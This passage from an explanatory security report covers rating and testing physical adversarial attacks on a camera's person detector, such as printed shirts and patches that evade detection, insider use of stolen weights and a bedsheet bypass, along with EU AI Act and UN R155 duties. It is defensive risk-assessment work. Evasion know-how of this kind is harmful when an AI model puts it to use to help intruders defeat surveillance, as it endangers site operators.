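$$\frac{\lambda_V}{\lambda_I}>\frac{p_I}{p_V}=\frac{27/36}{4/36}=6.75.$$

Visitors' attacks would pose as much risk as insiders' if visitors made about seven attempts for every one by an insider. That ratio is plausible if three employees can access the model's weights and a public road runs past the fence. Using the ends of the two intervals gives a break-even ratio between about 2 and 20, so testing more crossings in the visitor's shirt would help the operator decide.

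The ranking is most sensitive to the 7 points for the insider's knowledge. Without them, the insider's total falls to 11, both attackers have a risk value of 4, and the higher success rate puts the insider first. There is a good case for removing the points if the insider's job already provides access to the weights. Breier and Hou would also remove them if an attacker could recover the information from a unit bought elsewhere. The leakage test on a shop-bought camera can show whether this is possible. If the test recovers the weights, the visitor can use the insider's pattern too.

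Another weak point is the window of opportunity, which analysts understand very differently, according to criticism from within the car industry cited by Breier and Hou. If a second analyst rated the visitor's window "difficult" instead of "moderate", the visitor's total would rise to 14 and the risk value would fall to 3, the same as the insider's. The assessor should therefore write down what each level means at the site, such as "one attempt at night, with a guard within two minutes".

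A rating also changes when somebody publishes a working method. In one of Breier and Hou's examples, an electromagnetic pulse makes a chip skip a security check. The attack scores 27 points (very low feasibility) for the first attacker, but 11 (high) for a car owner who repeats the published method. Breier and Hou recommend basing the rating on the person who repeats the attack, since vehicles stay in use for many years. The same reasoning applies to a wall-mounted camera that will be in use for ten years.

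An easier attack path can make an adversarial pattern irrelevant. Breier and Hou define one path as dominating another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. Crossing the yard under a bedsheet takes no expertise or special knowledge, so it would dominate wearing the printed shirt. The definition doesn't include the success rate, so the tester still has to check that the bedsheet works. If it does, the operator should deal with it first and then rate the shirt again.

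A fence sensor would reduce the risk from both attackers, while better protection of the weights would reduce only the risk from the insider. Moving the valuables elsewhere would avoid the risk, and insurance would share it. If the operator retains the risk, they should record the reason and the assumption behind it, such as "nobody outside the company has the weights", so that somebody can check whether the assumption still holds.

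### Whether others can reproduce and apply the attack

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz proposed two questions for judging whether an attack is feasible. The first is whether somebody can reproduce the attack from its published description or code. The second is whether it can be applied in real conditions, with printing and placement errors, changing light and an imperfect view.

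The two researchers, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried this on GRAPHITE, an attack that computes patches for traffic signs. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the sign classifier, and wrote their own version of the attack because the paper left out important settings and the published code needed repairs. Their version succeeded 75% of the time under the original set of simulated changes in view and light, close to the original's 78%, but 55% of the time under a different set.

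Further simulations tested whether the attack would work in practice. A success rate of 70% fell to 35% when the picture was brighter and to 23% when the perspective changed. With several changes at once, including small errors in the patch's angle and colour, the rate was between 7% and 18%. The researchers also put printed patches on a real stop sign in a laboratory and found that moving the camera slightly could make the attack succeed or fail.

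They concluded that such attacks need significant resources and knowledge, which would currently lower the threat rating. This is useful evidence about a first attacker, but it comes from one attack on a classifier by researchers with limited time. It is weak evidence about somebody who buys a finished pattern, and noRecognition already sells patterned clothing. For the yard, the answer on reproduction could inform the points for time and expertise, and the answer on application would determine which success rate to report.

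### Whether a test can give the probability of an attack

Hamon and Junklewitz define risk as likelihood times impact, and they hoped that testing GRAPHITE would give some estimate of the likelihood. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* also equates feasibility with likelihood, rating an attack path's feasibility and then calling that rating "likelihood" when determining the risk. A true probability would let the operator compare the expected yearly loss with the price of a fence sensor.

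However, feasibility doesn't account for an attacker's motive. Hamon and Junklewitz themselves say the likelihood of an attack on traffic signs is hard to estimate. They point out that models of attackers' motives and costs lack data, and that someone could make a car misread a sign without computing an adversarial pattern. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, found that even the effort an attacker needs against a driving model can't be expressed as one number, so they use four values that people have to interpret separately.

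Where counts of real attempts exist, they can be used to estimate how many to expect. The identity service ID.me, for example, could use its record of attempts to fool its face checks to estimate next month's number. The yard has no such record, and its alarm log would omit successful attacks, because an undetected intruder sets off no alarm. The number of attempts also depends on the success rate, since more people will try a shirt once they hear that it works.

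A crossing test estimates the chance of success per attempt under the tested conditions. The number of attempts has to come from another source or be stated in the report as an assumption. The break-even ratio is useful because the operator can judge whether visitors would outnumber insiders seven to one without knowing how many there are of each.

### What a usable report contains

The report should let a second tester repeat the work and show the operator which results support the rating.

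| Part | What to record for the yard |
|---|---|
| System | Camera model and firmware, detector version and head, input size, score threshold (0.40), three-frame rule, active defences |
| Threat models | Goal, knowledge, access and number of tries for each attacker |
| Attack settings | Loss, surrogates, budget or printed size, iterations, simulated transformations, printer and cloth |
| Clean scores and controls | Alarms for the same people in their own clothes and in plain shirts; false alarms on ordinary nights |
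| Results | Crossings and evasions for each route, distance and light, with intervals |
| Failed attempts | Every pattern tried, and how the tester chose the one reported |
| Not tested | For example snow, groups of people, radio interference, a backdoor from the supplier |
| Rating | Points and reasons for each factor, and the assumptions that would change the ranking |
| Retest | The events and the date that call for a new test |

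The report should include failed attempts. The operator needs to know if only one of fifty patterns worked, and if all fifty failed, their settings show whether the tester tried hard enough. The report should also list untested conditions, such as snowy nights, so that nobody assumes "no weakness found" covers them.

A road trial in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) shows the value of stating controls and conditions. The researchers drove at about 7 km/h towards a person with a sheet of A4 paper, using the same car, camera and person each time. The detector's confidence stayed above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but the detector missed the person completely when the sheet had the patch printed on it, so the sheet alone doesn't explain the miss. However, the study describes the patch both as attached to the person's chest and as held by the person.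 Anyone repeating the test would need to know which, because a held sheet can tilt and sits closer to the camera.

The report should also grade the evidence for any resistance it credits. Breier and Hou distinguish between resistance that a team only argues for, resistance documented in an evaluation summary, and resistance demonstrated by reviewable tests on representative hardware. A description of a defence's design gets no credit because it doesn't show how strong the defence is. A vendor's statement that its camera "includes patch protection" should therefore not change the yard's rating. The pattern files should go in a restricted annex because a thief could print them.

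### When to repeat the test

Not every change requires another 108 crossings.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Score threshold or alarm rule | Replay the recorded crossings; if the threshold is lower, compute a new insider pattern too |
| Detector weights or defence | Compute new patterns against the update, run the old ones as well, then repeat some physical trials |
| Camera, firmware or yard lamps | Physical trials and light tests |
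| Newly published attack on this type of detector | Try it on a copy; print it if it works |
| Theft of the weights | Rate the risk again at once, using the insider's existing results |

A lower threshold requires a new pattern because the insider's old one pushed scores only just below 0.40. At a threshold of 0.30, the old pattern might fail, but one computed for 0.25 might work.

Breier and Hou list three reasons to revisit a decision: a change to the system or to the attackers under consideration, a new secret or security check that needs protection, and a published attack on a component in use. An attack can be published without any action by the operator, so someone has to watch for it. A yearly review also makes sense for the yard, because trees grow and people move lamps without telling the operator.

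### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Their instructions must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address poisoned training data, tampered models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

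These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the original date of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in section A of Annex I

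Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An operator who retrains an older detector should therefore check whether retraining changes its design significantly.

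Many detectors fall outside these duties. The yard camera reports "person" without identifying anybody, so its status depends on what the site uses it for. AI in machinery is no longer directly subject to the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). Pavlitska and colleagues give automated driving as an example of a high-risk use for which the Act requires robustness, but Article 15 doesn't apply directly to type-approved cars, which come under section B of Annex I. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Articles 102 to 109 instead require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account.

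Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify which attacks to test, what perturbation budget to use or what score counts as a pass. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists robustness test reports as one way to demonstrate compliance, which is a reasonable interpretation but not the law's wording. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in the provisions and aim to inform future standards and measurement methods. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), providers who follow such standards will benefit from a presumption of conformity once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal.

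### What vehicle approval requires

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) is the more direct rule for cars. To get a vehicle type approved, the manufacturer must assess the risks exhaustively, add proportionate protections and test whether they work. The application must describe the tests and their outcomes. The approval authority then tests a sample of the protections itself, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. If the manufacturer rates every physical attack as very low, the authority is therefore less likely to test those attacks.

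After approval, the manufacturer must keep the risk assessment current, report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work, and notify the authority of changes that affect cybersecurity. The certificate for its security management system lasts at most three years.

The regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, and gives the example of a magnet held to a gearbox sensor. The list doesn't mention adversarial images, patches or altered road signs. Assessors can infer that these belong in the assessment, because the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk". Using ISO/SAE 21434 is also an inference, because the regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's staff should know.

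Official guidance on carrying out the approval focuses on the management system and the vehicle as a whole. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes an audit with interviews, and the Italian Type Approval Authority's *UN 155 Guidelines* (2022) include a model report for assessing and testing a vehicle. Regulation 155 sets no test for an object detector, so a manufacturer and its approval authority have to agree on which patches, distances and speeds are sufficient to test.
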